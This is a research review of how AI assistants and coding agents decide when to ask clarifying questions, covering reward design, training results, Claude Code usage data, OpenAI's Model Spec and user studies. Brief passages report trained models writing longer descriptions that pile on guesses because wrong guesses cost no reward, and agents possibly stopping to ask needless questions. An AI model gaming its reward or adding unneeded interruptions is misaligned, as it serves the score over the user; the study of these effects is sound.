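Let $H$ be the set of hidden details and $w_i$ the weight of detail $i$. For a final description $y$, the check $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if $y$ states the detail and 0 if it doesn't. Gemini makes this judgment from the description alone. The recovered utility is

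$$u_{\text{rec}}(y)=\frac{\sum_{i\in H} w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i\in H} w_i}$$

Suppose the program had hidden only five details of the caution sign. The weights in the table come from the study, but the conversation is invented.

| Hidden detail | Weight | What the assistant did | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a black horse and buggy | 0.9 | Asked what is on the sign | 1 |
| The horse and buggy face right | 0.7 | Asked which way they face | 1 |
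| The sky is blue | 0.7 | Guessed it | 1 |
| The sign is weathered | 0.6 | Described the sign as new | 0 |
| There is a tree | 0.5 | Didn't mention one | 0 |

The weighted score is 2.3/3.4, or about 0.68. With equal weights it is 3/5, or 0.6. Pranav M R and colleagues used equal weights both in training and in their reported results. Using the importance weights would not have changed the ranking of their 15 test conditions.

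The blue sky counts even though the assistant never asked about it. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed only the sky would score 0.2, so the questions in this conversation were worth 0.4. More generally, let $V_t$ be the best recovery the assistant can expect after $t$ answers. The value of question $t$ is then $V_t-V_{t-1}$, and over $q$ questions the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{q}(V_t-V_{t-1})=V_q-V_0$$

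$V_0$ depends on the request and on how well the model guesses, and no question can change it. Rewarding the final recovery therefore rewards the total value of information, as long as the model uses the answers well when it writes the description. This reward also gives the question about what is on the sign some credit for making the question about direction possible.

The reward doesn't measure whether the description keeps the details in the original request. The assistant is prompted to keep them, but a description that dropped the two birds would score the same.

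### Comparing conversations about the same request

The assistant was Qwen3-8B, an openly available model. In each round of training, the program picked eight requests and had the model hold 32 conversations about each one. With a patient user, every conversation contained exactly $k$ questions, one per hidden detail, so ideal questions could recover everything. The program then compared each conversation's reward $r_j$ with the average for the same request:

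$$A_j=r_j-\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i$$

If there were only four conversations about the caution sign, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average would be 0.5 and the values of $A$ would be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Training makes the model's text in the two better conversations more likely and its text in the two worse ones less likely. Without subtracting the average, training would make even the text in the worst conversation more likely. If the model nearly always guesses a detail correctly, that detail raises all the rewards for the request alike, so it has little effect on $A$.

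This is a variant of group relative policy optimisation, a common algorithm. The standard version, which Li and colleagues used for their final-outcome rewards, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division would give a request whose conversations differ by one recovered detail out of fifteen about as much influence as one whose conversations differ by ten. Pranav M R and colleagues left out the division, so a request has more influence when its conversations differ more in the number of details recovered.

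Every word the model wrote in a conversation, including its private reasoning, gets the same value of $A$, so a useless question in a good conversation also becomes more likely. The training depends on useful questions appearing more often in the better conversations. It used about 150,000 conversations across two runs.

### Results with simulated users

One run used a patient user who answered every question. The other used an impatient user who could stop at any point. The table shows the percentage of hidden details recovered on the 78 test requests. (The rounded figures follow from the differences the researchers report.)

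| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient user | Trained with impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Model decides when to stop, patient user | about 12% | about 70% | about 63% |
| Model decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

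With a patient user and a fixed number of questions, training with that user raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. The same training made no significant difference when the models couldn't ask anything, so the gain came from the conversation and not from better guessing. Asking about 8.6 questions per request, rather than none, raised the untrained model's recovery by only 13 percentage points, compared with 65 for the trained model.

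The model trained with impatient users improved slightly without questions, from 14.8% to 18.2%, possibly because it had learned to write longer descriptions. In conversations with a patient user and a fixed number of questions, its descriptions were about 130 words longer than the untrained model's. A wrong guess about a hidden detail scores no worse than leaving the detail out, so adding more guesses can raise the score but not lower it.

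The trained models' questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average, although they were prompted to ask one short question. When the models chose how much to ask, their advantage over the untrained model was 45 to 58 points. Adjusting for the number of questions and the length of questions, answers and descriptions reduced this advantage to 6 to 17 points. The adjustment probably removes some of the real benefit, since a good question often gets a longer answer. But it shows that the improvement came with more for the user to read and write.

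### Practising with impatient users

The impatient user has a limit $p$ on how many questions it will answer, which the assistant doesn't know. If the assistant may ask up to $B$ questions, the chance that the user stops after at most $b$ answers is

$$\Pr(p\le b)=\left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With $B=4$, the user answers one question before stopping 12.5% of the time, two 23%, three 30%, and all four 35%. The researchers expected that practising with such a user might teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first.

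Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage. Even when the test user was impatient, the model trained with patient users recovered more, by about 3 points with a fixed number of questions and 4 points when the model could choose how many to ask. Each kind of training was run only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The equal weights may be part of the reason. If every detail is worth the same, the model gains nothing by asking about the horse and buggy before the tree when the user leaves early. It gains only by starting with questions that are more likely to recover some detail, or several at once, and those questions are also useful with a patient user.

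*Not Every User Says It All* found a similar pattern in customer-service agents. It made users less informative by replacing random sentences in their replies with a note that the words were inaudible. Agents trained on these incomplete replies served such users no better than agents trained on complete replies, once variation between runs was taken into account. On one set of shopping tasks, training on complete replies did better in 22 of 24 comparisons, with an average lead of 7 points across all 24. Telling the agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap but barely changed their success.

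Assigning credit to individual turns worked better. The agent wrote down what the task needed and what was still missing, and the program compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. On a set of booking tasks, this raised a small model's success with incomplete replies from 72.0% to 76.8%. Pranav M R and colleagues gave every turn in a conversation the same credit, so their impatient-user training might also benefit from this method.

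### What to ask and when to stop

The training did not include deciding when to stop asking questions. Either the program fixed the number of questions or the simulated user ended the conversation, and the reward included no penalty for asking. In the tests where the models could choose when to stop, they were given a separate prompt before each question to decide whether they needed another. They could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details.

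Both trained models asked far more questions than the untrained one, which rarely asked any, so learning to ask good questions also made the models more likely to ask. But they stopped asking earlier than in the fixed condition and recovered 7 to 13 points less. The next table shows the results with a patient user.

| Training user | Questions, number fixed | Questions, model decides | Recovery lost | Loss per question left out |
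|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 8.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Impatient | 8.6 | 3.8 | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |

Pranav M R and colleagues call this under-asking, which is correct if questions carry no penalty, as in training. But if full recovery is worth 100 points and each question subtracts 4, the questions that the impatient-trained model left out would, on average, have gained less than the penalty, while those that the patient-trained model left out would have gained slightly more. With a penalty of 5 points, both models would have been right, on average, to leave them out. These averages don't show whether the models stopped early on the right requests.

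The same reward could be extended to teach the model when to stop asking questions. The model would decide during training whether to ask another question, and a conversation with $q$ questions would earn a reward of $u_{\text{rec}}-cq$. Pranav M R and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't clear how well their model could learn to stop.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* gives an example of training a model to decide when to stop asking questions. A shopper refers to one of several items in a scene, and the assistant must work out which one. A right answer adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. The researchers trained a language model by imitation and then left it unchanged. At every turn, it writes a possible question and a possible answer. They used reinforcement learning to train only a small additional component that chooses between the two. The full system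 stopped after the right number of questions in 85% of the cases that needed two and 83% of those that needed three or more, compared with 89% and 67% for the imitation-trained model alone.

More than 99% of that component's decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item remained possible. The rule is sensible given the penalty for asking, because guessing between two equally likely items earns 0 on average, while asking a question that determines which is right earns 0.9. But the program gives the component a list of the remaining items. No such list exists for the details missing from a request for a picture, so a model would have to judge for itself whether anything worth asking about remains.

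Li and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the two skills need different rewards. Removing the bonus for asking about ambiguous queries nearly stopped the model from asking. Removing the reward for informative questions instead reduced how often it asked about ambiguous queries only from 87% to 76%, and lowered the score for its answers after a question from 0.77 to 0.70.

### People recreating photographs

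Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained model with real users in a preregistered study. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for it and answered the assistant's questions one at a time. They could stop at any point, up to a limit of 15 questions, and the program then generated a single image. Each person did six rounds in random order, three with the trained model and three with the untrained one, with a different photograph each time. The photograph stayed visible throughout, and the researchers promised a bonus for close matches in the instructions.

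The analysis covers 76 people and 456 rounds. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who took less than 30 minutes but lowered the limit to 25, which affected three participants. They used an embedding model to measure how close the results were. Such a model turns texts and images into lists of numbers so that a program can calculate their similarity. The gains in the table compare the participant's first prompt with the assistant's final description, or the images made from each.

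| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, description to reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity, image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Text generated by the model, in tokens | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled both gains while people answered about two fewer questions. It also generated less than half as much text, mainly because it reasoned less before asking. The improvement is statistically reliable but small. The trained model's advantage in image similarity was 0.0075, compared with about 0.05 with patient simulated users. People had the photograph in front of them and wrote a median of 74 words before the first question, so there were probably fewer missing details left to recover.

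The researchers also compared the descriptions directly with the photographs. With both assistants, the final descriptions did slightly worse on this measure than the participants' first prompts, though the gap was smaller with the trained assistant. The researchers suggest that the measure may be sensitive to the length and specificity of the text.

People finished sooner with the trained assistant because they answered fewer questions. Each answer added about 46 seconds to a round, and when the researchers held the number of answers equal, rounds took the same time with either assistant. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers to them were about 17 words longer.

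It isn't certain why people stopped earlier. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that users stop once they feel they have said enough, but longer questions may also have tired them. Tired users could still have ended up with better images, since two full answers could produce a better image than five short ones. The study didn't measure mental effort, so the lower number of questions doesn't establish that the trained assistant was easier to use. It also doesn't show that the model had learned when to stop, because the participants always made that decision.

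### Topics instead of single details

The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more broad ones. It typically asked what the background should include, whereas the untrained model might ask what colour the lanterns were. People answered in fuller sentences and guessed less.

These questions suited the simulated user's rules, under which a completely open question got nothing but the model could name a topic and let the user choose the detail. Of the details that the user revealed to the patient-trained model, 81% came from such questions, so the model had learned which parts of a picture to ask about more than which individual details were missing.

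Broad questions have an advantage with real people, who can mention several things at once and put the important ones first. A user making a furniture advertisement could describe the table even if the assistant didn't know it mattered. But the user has to notice what is missing, which is much easier while looking at the photograph. Someone with only a rough idea of a picture may find it easier to choose a colour for the lanterns than to say what belongs in the background.

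The researchers prompted the untrained model to ask one short question and didn't try prompting it to ask broad ones. Such a prompt might provide some of the benefit without training.

### Details that change the decision

Counting every hidden detail equally rewards the assistant for recovering many facts, even if only a few of them matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a program can calculate the difference. An agent plans deliveries, staff rotas or similar operations for a person who knows facts missing from the records. The value of a hidden fact $h$ is

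$$\Delta_h=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\,\ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

where $\theta$ is the planning problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it. The loss $\ell$ of a plan $x$ runs from 0 for the best plan to 1 for one that can't work. $\Delta_h$ is the worst loss that the safest plan can suffer if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. It is zero when one plan is best either way.

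In one task, two vehicles each have to return earlier than the records state. To an agent that knows only the records, one vehicle's new deadline has a value of 0.353 and the other's has none, although the two facts sound equally important. Four leading language models discovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. The models were barely selective, and an overall count of discovered facts would not have shown this.

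No such calculation exists for pictures, because the value of a detail depends on the user's purpose. The importance weights in Pranav M R and colleagues' data don't account for that purpose, because Gemini assigned them by how much the image would change. The wood of the breakfast table would therefore have the same weight in a furniture advertisement as in a cereal advertisement. A model trained on this reward can learn which details descriptions usually contain, but it gets no practice at working out what a particular user needs the picture for.

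### A fixed target and one comparison

The photograph gave every participant a complete and unchanging goal, but people who commission a picture may not know what they want until they see a draft, may accept many different results, or may want the assistant to make some of the choices. In those cases, the assistant has no fixed list of hidden details to recover, and a question can change what the user wants. The researchers also measured similarity to the photograph without asking participants to rate the images or say which assistant they preferred, so it is unclear whether users would notice the reliable gain of 0.0075.

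The study trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, for one kind of task and compared it only with its untrained version. The comparison is good evidence that training improved the model's questions, and the results with people show that some of the improvement carried over from simulated users to real ones. The study did not test whether a stronger model would ask equally good questions without training, or whether this reward works better than those of Wu and colleagues or Andukuri and colleagues, who also trained models on simulated conversations. Developers could try the method on other tasks, such as writing or travel planning, if they can obtain complete descriptions of what users want and check the result one detail at a time.

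## Coding agents and the decision to interrupt

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits a program and runs commands until it has finished a task, which can take minutes or hours. Like a chatbot, it must choose between asking and guessing, but working alone for that long changes when asking is worthwhile.

An agent can often find a missing fact itself. If a request doesn't mention the version of Python, the agent can usually read it from the project's files, so asking would waste the user's time. When deciding whether to ask, the agent should compare asking with the best it could do after looking for the answer, rather than with an immediate guess.

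Wrong assumptions also build up. An agent that makes ten independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be right, gets all ten right only 60% of the time. If an agent chooses the wrong file format in the first minute and the user notices an hour later, much of the hour's work may need redoing. Under the rule for guessing first and being corrected later, an agent that is 90% sure should guess only if a correction is less than ten times as much trouble as a question. A wrong guess usually becomes harder to correct as the agent builds on it, which favours asking early, but at that point the agent has seen little of the code and may not know what to ask.

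An agent should be more willing to ask before an action that can't be undone. With the first section's numbers, a perfect question is worth asking when the agent is less than 80% sure. If the agent is about to delete files, and deleting the wrong ones would do nine times as much harm as deleting the right ones would do good, that threshold rises to 98%, so an agent that is 95% sure should still ask.

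Finally, the user may be away. A question sent five minutes into the work can leave the agent idle until the user returns, a delay the agent could have avoided by asking before the user left.

### Which missing information matters

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, ICML 2026) studied questions that an agent asks before it starts work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from open-source software projects, each with tests that a correct solution must pass.

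The researchers read experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified issues and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues three times, leaving out a random selection of the categories it contained. An agent running Seed OSS 36B, an openly available model, attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking anything. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full text.

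The researchers used Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the things that produced it, to estimate how much each category contributed to success. Suppose an issue can include an error message, the software version, both or neither, and the agent's chance of success in each case is as follows.

| Information in the issue | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Version only | 25% |
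| Error message only | 35% |
| Both | 50% |

Adding the error message first raises the chance by 15 points, and adding it after the version raises it by 25. Its Shapley value is the average, 20 points. The version adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its value is 10. Together the two values account for the full 30-point gain, including the part that appears only when the agent has both. In general, if there are $n$ categories in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ is the chance of success with the information in $S$, the value of category $i$ is

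$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the categories in $S$ come before $i$.

The researchers couldn't observe every combination of categories for every issue, so they trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories present and calculated Shapley values for its predictions. They then averaged the size of each category's contribution over the issues. The table gives the weights they derived for the training reward, which match each category's share of the total.

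| Category | Example of what is missing | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or a description of the wrong output | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The version of Python or the operating system | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 0.105 |
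| External references | The contents of a linked document | 0.065 |

It makes sense that error information ranks first, because an error message often points to the file where the problem is. But the ranking is uncertain, since the margins of error overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call the order an indicative trend. The ranking also averages the size of each contribution and ignores its direction, so a category could rank high even if including it made success less likely.

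The scores also depend on how often GPT-5 hid each category. In a simple additive model, a category hidden in half the issues would score almost three times as high as one hidden in a tenth, even if both affected success equally. GPT-5 could hide external references only in issues that had some, which may partly explain their low weight.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the information people most often leave out isn't the information that matters most. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of the 112 issues and error information from 33%, but their table swaps the two figures. If the table is right, the conclusion is wrong, because people most often leave out error information, which is the most important category.

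### Which questions users can answer

A question about an important category is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. To study this, the researchers had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 of the rewritten issues. GPT-5 then checked each question against the full and shortened versions of the issue. It labeled a question answerable if only the full version contained the answer, redundant if the shortened version already did, and unanswerable if neither did.

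Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or do, such as sharing an error log or running a test and reporting the output. They were narrow and called for exact values. A user can answer "Which Python version?" but usually can't say in what order a program's internal components run. With more questions per issue, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success levelled off.

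The full issue is only a rough guide to what its author knows. People leave out details they could easily look up, such as their operating system, and this test counts questions about them as unanswerable. A real user might also run a new check for the agent, but the simulated user can only repeat what the issue's author wrote. The test therefore probably underrates some useful questions, especially those that ask the user to try something.

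### A reward for relevant, answerable questions

Using the agent's eventual success as the reward would have required a full coding session, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions the model tried. CollabLLM could simulate a few turns of conversation to score a reply, but this would have been much more expensive. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead scored the questions directly, with four measures:

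$$r=\tfrac14\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}}+r_{\text{diversity}}+r_{\text{answerability}}+r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The first is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer. The second is the share that aren't too similar to one another or to questions about other issues, which discourages stock phrases. The third is the share the user can answer, and the fourth is the average weight of the categories the questions ask about. A judge model checks the measures in this order, and if a set of questions fails one, it stops and the reward is zero. The check for redundant questions comes first because a question the issue already answers would otherwise pass as answerable.

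Suppose a model asks for a screenshot of an error, the software version and the internal order of two components, and the user can answer only the first two. None of the questions is redundant or generic. With the weights above, relevance is (0.340 + 0.163 + 0.184)/3 = 0.229, and the reward is

$$\tfrac14\,(1+1+0.667+0.229)=0.724$$

Dropping the unanswerable question raises the reward to 0.813. Dropping the version question as well raises it to 0.835, even though the user could have answered it and the reply might have helped. Because every part of the reward is a share or an average, a second useful question adds nothing unless it is better than the first. The reward therefore favours good questions but can't tell the model how many to ask. (The relevance scores that the researchers report are higher than these weights allow, so their program must rescale them, but averaging has the same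 effect on any scale.)

The model they trained, CLARITI, is based on Qwen3-8B. They trained it first on 3,000 examples of incomplete issues with suitable questions, then on 1,000 more using reinforcement learning. CLARITI only writes one message of questions. A simulated user answers them, and a separate agent receives the answers and does the programming. That agent stays the same throughout, so any difference in success comes from the questions.

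### Similar success with fewer questions

The table shows results on 250 incomplete issues. The last column is the success rate minus 2 points per question, on a scale where a solved issue is worth 100. The researchers didn't use such a penalty.

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable | Score at 2 points per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – | 22.4 |
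| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% | 25.4 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% | 30.8 |
| CLARITI, imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% | 21.2 |
| CLARITI, no answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% | 19.4 |
| CLARITI, no relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% | 27.6 |
| Full issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 | – | 41.6 |

CLARITI resolved about as many issues as GPT-5, with a difference of only three, while asking 41% fewer questions. The paper's headline result is that CLARITI reached 88% of the success rate achieved with full issues, but the agent reached 54% of that rate without asking anything. It is more informative to compare how much of the loss from missing information each model recovered, which was 75% for CLARITI, 69% for GPT-5 and 38% for GPT-5 nano.

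The earlier *Ambig-SWE* (2025) also gave a simulated user the full issue and let coding agents ask about what was missing. Performance with the full issue sets a realistic upper limit, so researchers can measure how much of the lost performance agents recover by asking questions.

Each of CLARITI's questions raised the success rate by 4.8 points on average, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5's. With a penalty of 2 points per question, CLARITI's and GPT-5's questions were still worth asking, but GPT-5 nano's were not. With a penalty of 5 points, it would have been better to ask nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe CLARITI's smaller number of questions as roughly half the user interactions. However, each model sends all its questions in a single message, so CLARITI gives the user fewer questions to answer but interrupts them no less often.

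Fewer than four in ten of CLARITI's questions were answerable according to the researchers' own test. CLARITI stood out for what it asked about, with 26.4% of its questions concerning error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF file, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting program's stretchable spacing, which few people reporting a bug would know. However, CLARITI asked less than GPT-5 about implementation details, the category with the second-highest weight, perhaps because users can seldom answer such questions.

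The results are harder to interpret when parts of the reward are removed. Without the answerability reward, success fell to 24.4%, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent. But this is still slightly above the rate with no questions, and GPT-5 nano did better with questions that were no more answerable. The version trained only by imitation asked questions that were more answerable than the full model's and gained almost nothing from them, though it asked only half as many. So the scores used in training predict success only loosely. Without the relevance reward, the agent resolved 12 fewer issues out of 250. This is some evidence that the weights helped, but one training run isn't enough to show that these particular weights were needed.

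CLARITI asks its questions before the agent starts work, so the study doesn't test whether a model can tell which facts the agent could find itself, or whether it would interrupt at the right moment later. The paper also reports that CLARITI is worse than GPT-5 at spotting gaps that only someone who understands the code would notice.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

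Anthropic compared how often Claude asked clarifying questions with how often people interrupted it in 500,000 sessions. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted more as tasks became more complex, but their rate rose more slowly.

Summaries of the study often compare Claude with its users on the same tasks instead. CFA UK, a professional body for investment analysts, reposted a version of Anthropic's summary in which, on the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Cosmic, a software company, gives the figures as 16.4% of turns for Claude and 7.1% for users. Both comparisons can be true. If Cosmic's figure is right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

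Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for stops and interruptions. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To give Claude technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To obtain test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude was too slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
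| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request. Offering a choice between approaches can also be a clarifying question, since it lets the user say what they want. Together, these two kinds make up about half of all stops. A request for a password is different, because the agent can't continue by guessing.

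The large share of choices between approaches fits how users divide the work with the agent. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic estimated that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Users are therefore more likely to want to decide a question about the goal than one about how to write a function.

These data can't show whether each stop was needed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. If a user picks the approach Claude would have taken anyway, the question changed nothing but still counts as a stop. The data also don't show how often Claude should have asked but didn't. The interruptions to supply context or corrections are the best hint of under-asking, though some probably corrected programming mistakes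 that no question would have prevented.

The increase in questions with task complexity is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. Complex tasks probably involve longer turns with more decisions, so an agent that asked at random moments would also ask in more turns. Counting questions per decision, or per minute of work, would be a better test. Since a turn ends when Claude asks a question, frequent questions also leave people fewer chances to interrupt.

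Experienced users rely more on the agent to stop when it should. Claude Code asks for approval before every action by default, but users can turn this off. New users turned it off in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it, but they can interrupt only while they are watching.

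Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked before every such action would interrupt about once in 125 actions. The classifications are estimates, and the rate must vary widely between an agent that edits code and one that answers customers.

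### OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells a model deciding whether to ask a clarifying question to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". The model should first look for the missing information in context or trusted sources, such as files and web pages. It should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would be too harmful or the request is too unclear. If a question would be trivial, the model should state its assumption and let the user correct it.

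This is the same trade-off as in the value-of-information formula, without the numbers. OpenAI's examples show where it draws the line:

- Someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. Asking which one first breaks the rule.
- Someone asks who is on the roster of the Giants, which could mean any of three teams. The model should ask, unless it knows from earlier conversations which team the user follows.
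- A developer wants some code translated into JavaScript and nothing else in the reply. The model should assume a common runtime environment and say so in a comment in the code.

In the JavaScript example, another program may be reading the reply, so there may be nobody to answer a question, but the model can still leave a comment telling the developer what it assumed. A coding agent whose user is away can likewise record its assumptions as it works. OpenAI also tells models to continue with preliminary work, when they can, while they wait for an answer to a question, which reduces the delay.

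The rule on clarifying questions is a guideline, the lowest of five levels of authority, so a user or developer can override it if the context makes clear that they want something else. Two rules for agents have the highest level, which nobody can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date them to September 2025. One requires the agent and user to agree in advance on what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The other requires the agent to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones.

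OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants an agent to book a business trip to London. The agent lists its plan, including a $4,000 budget and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for approval once before booking anything. This settles several missing details in one exchange while the user is still there. In another example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The agent suggests archiving them instead, so the user can recover any removed by mistake. A wrong guess does less harm when the action is reversible, so the agent has less need to ask about each email.

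The document also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything. Once they do, the agent learns nothing from their approval, and asking before a dangerous action offers little protection.

This wording comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently in August 2026. The notes on these updates don't list any change to the rule on clarifying questions, though they mention small edits without describing them.

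OpenAI tested how well its models follow its Model Spec as a whole, using 596 short conversations graded by GPT-5 Thinking (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe don't report a separate score for clarifying questions, and the tests leave out agents, so the results don't show whether a coding agent asks before doing something irreversible. Even a separate score for one rule would be a rough estimate, because the conversations cover 225 different points, an average of fewer than three conversations per point.

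## What users want and how questions affect their judgment

How much a wrong guess harms people and how much a question inconveniences them both depend on the user, and simulated users are a poor guide to either. Studies of real people better show how often wrong guesses cause trouble and which questions people welcome. One recent experiment also examined how people judge the result after answering a question.

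### Vague requests and wrong guesses

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Claude read the conversations and answered the Stanford researchers' questions about each one, and Anthropic gave the researchers the totals but not the conversations. Claude found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of the conversations. The table shows where it came from.

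| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A vague request that the model misread | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| A vague request alone | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| A user with hostile intent | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| The model alone, mostly through limited abilities or invented facts | 38.6% | 19.2% |

About 30% of all conversations involved vague requests, and in about 21% the model also guessed wrong. A clarifying question might have prevented many of those wrong guesses, which suggests that the model asks too few questions in ordinary use.

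This doesn't mean Claude should open every conversation with a question. Even if one question always prevented the misreading, the rule for guessing first and being corrected later implies that asking everyone would be worthwhile only if clearing up a misreading were at least 4.8 times as much trouble as answering a question.

Users often cleared up the problem themselves. In half of the conversations with friction, they corrected the model or supplied missing information, and in another 22% they reworded the request. Claude judged that the friction led to progress or a better result in 61.8% of the conversations where users made a direct correction. Anthropic (2026) suggests that seeing Claude attempt a task helps people find out where their request was unclear. If so, some wrong guesses are useful as drafts, but these figures don't show how the same conversations would have gone if Claude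 had asked first. Relying on users to correct a draft is also riskier when the stakes are high. Among conversations with a definite task, 56% involved work that affects other people, is hard to undo or could otherwise do serious damage.

The figures are also less certain than their decimals suggest. Shao and colleagues counted "clarification loops" as friction, so some of the 9.3% may be conversations in which Claude asked too many questions about a vague request. The researchers also tested each of their labeling questions to Claude on only ten public conversations. Claude's labels agreed with theirs 56% of the time at first, and they reworded the questions until it got all ten right. This is little evidence of how accurately Claude labeled the next quarter of a million conversations.

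Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in any conversation if the question requires it to name one. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by first having Claude decide whether there was any friction. But if Claude said yes, it then had to decide who was at fault.

### Which questions people welcome

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies of document writing and health advice in which people preferred the assistant's output, or found the assistant more helpful, when it asked questions first. It also cites *Ask Before or After?* (2026), which found that questions can raise trust and confidence but also take more mental effort.

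The quality of the questions matters a good deal. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people search the web, some with an ordinary search page and some with a clarifying question above the results. One task was to plan a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question asked which Bellevue the person meant and offered five choices. A poor one asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. People clicked an answer to 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones. The table shows how they rated the search afterwards.

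| Questions during the search | Satisfaction (1–5) | Found it helpful | Found it unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| A poor one, later another poor one | 2.97 | 48% | 47% |
| A poor one, later a good one | 3.04 | 56% | 40% |
| A good one, later a poor one | 3.28 | 64% | 27% |
| A good one, later another good one | 3.33 | 65% | 27% |

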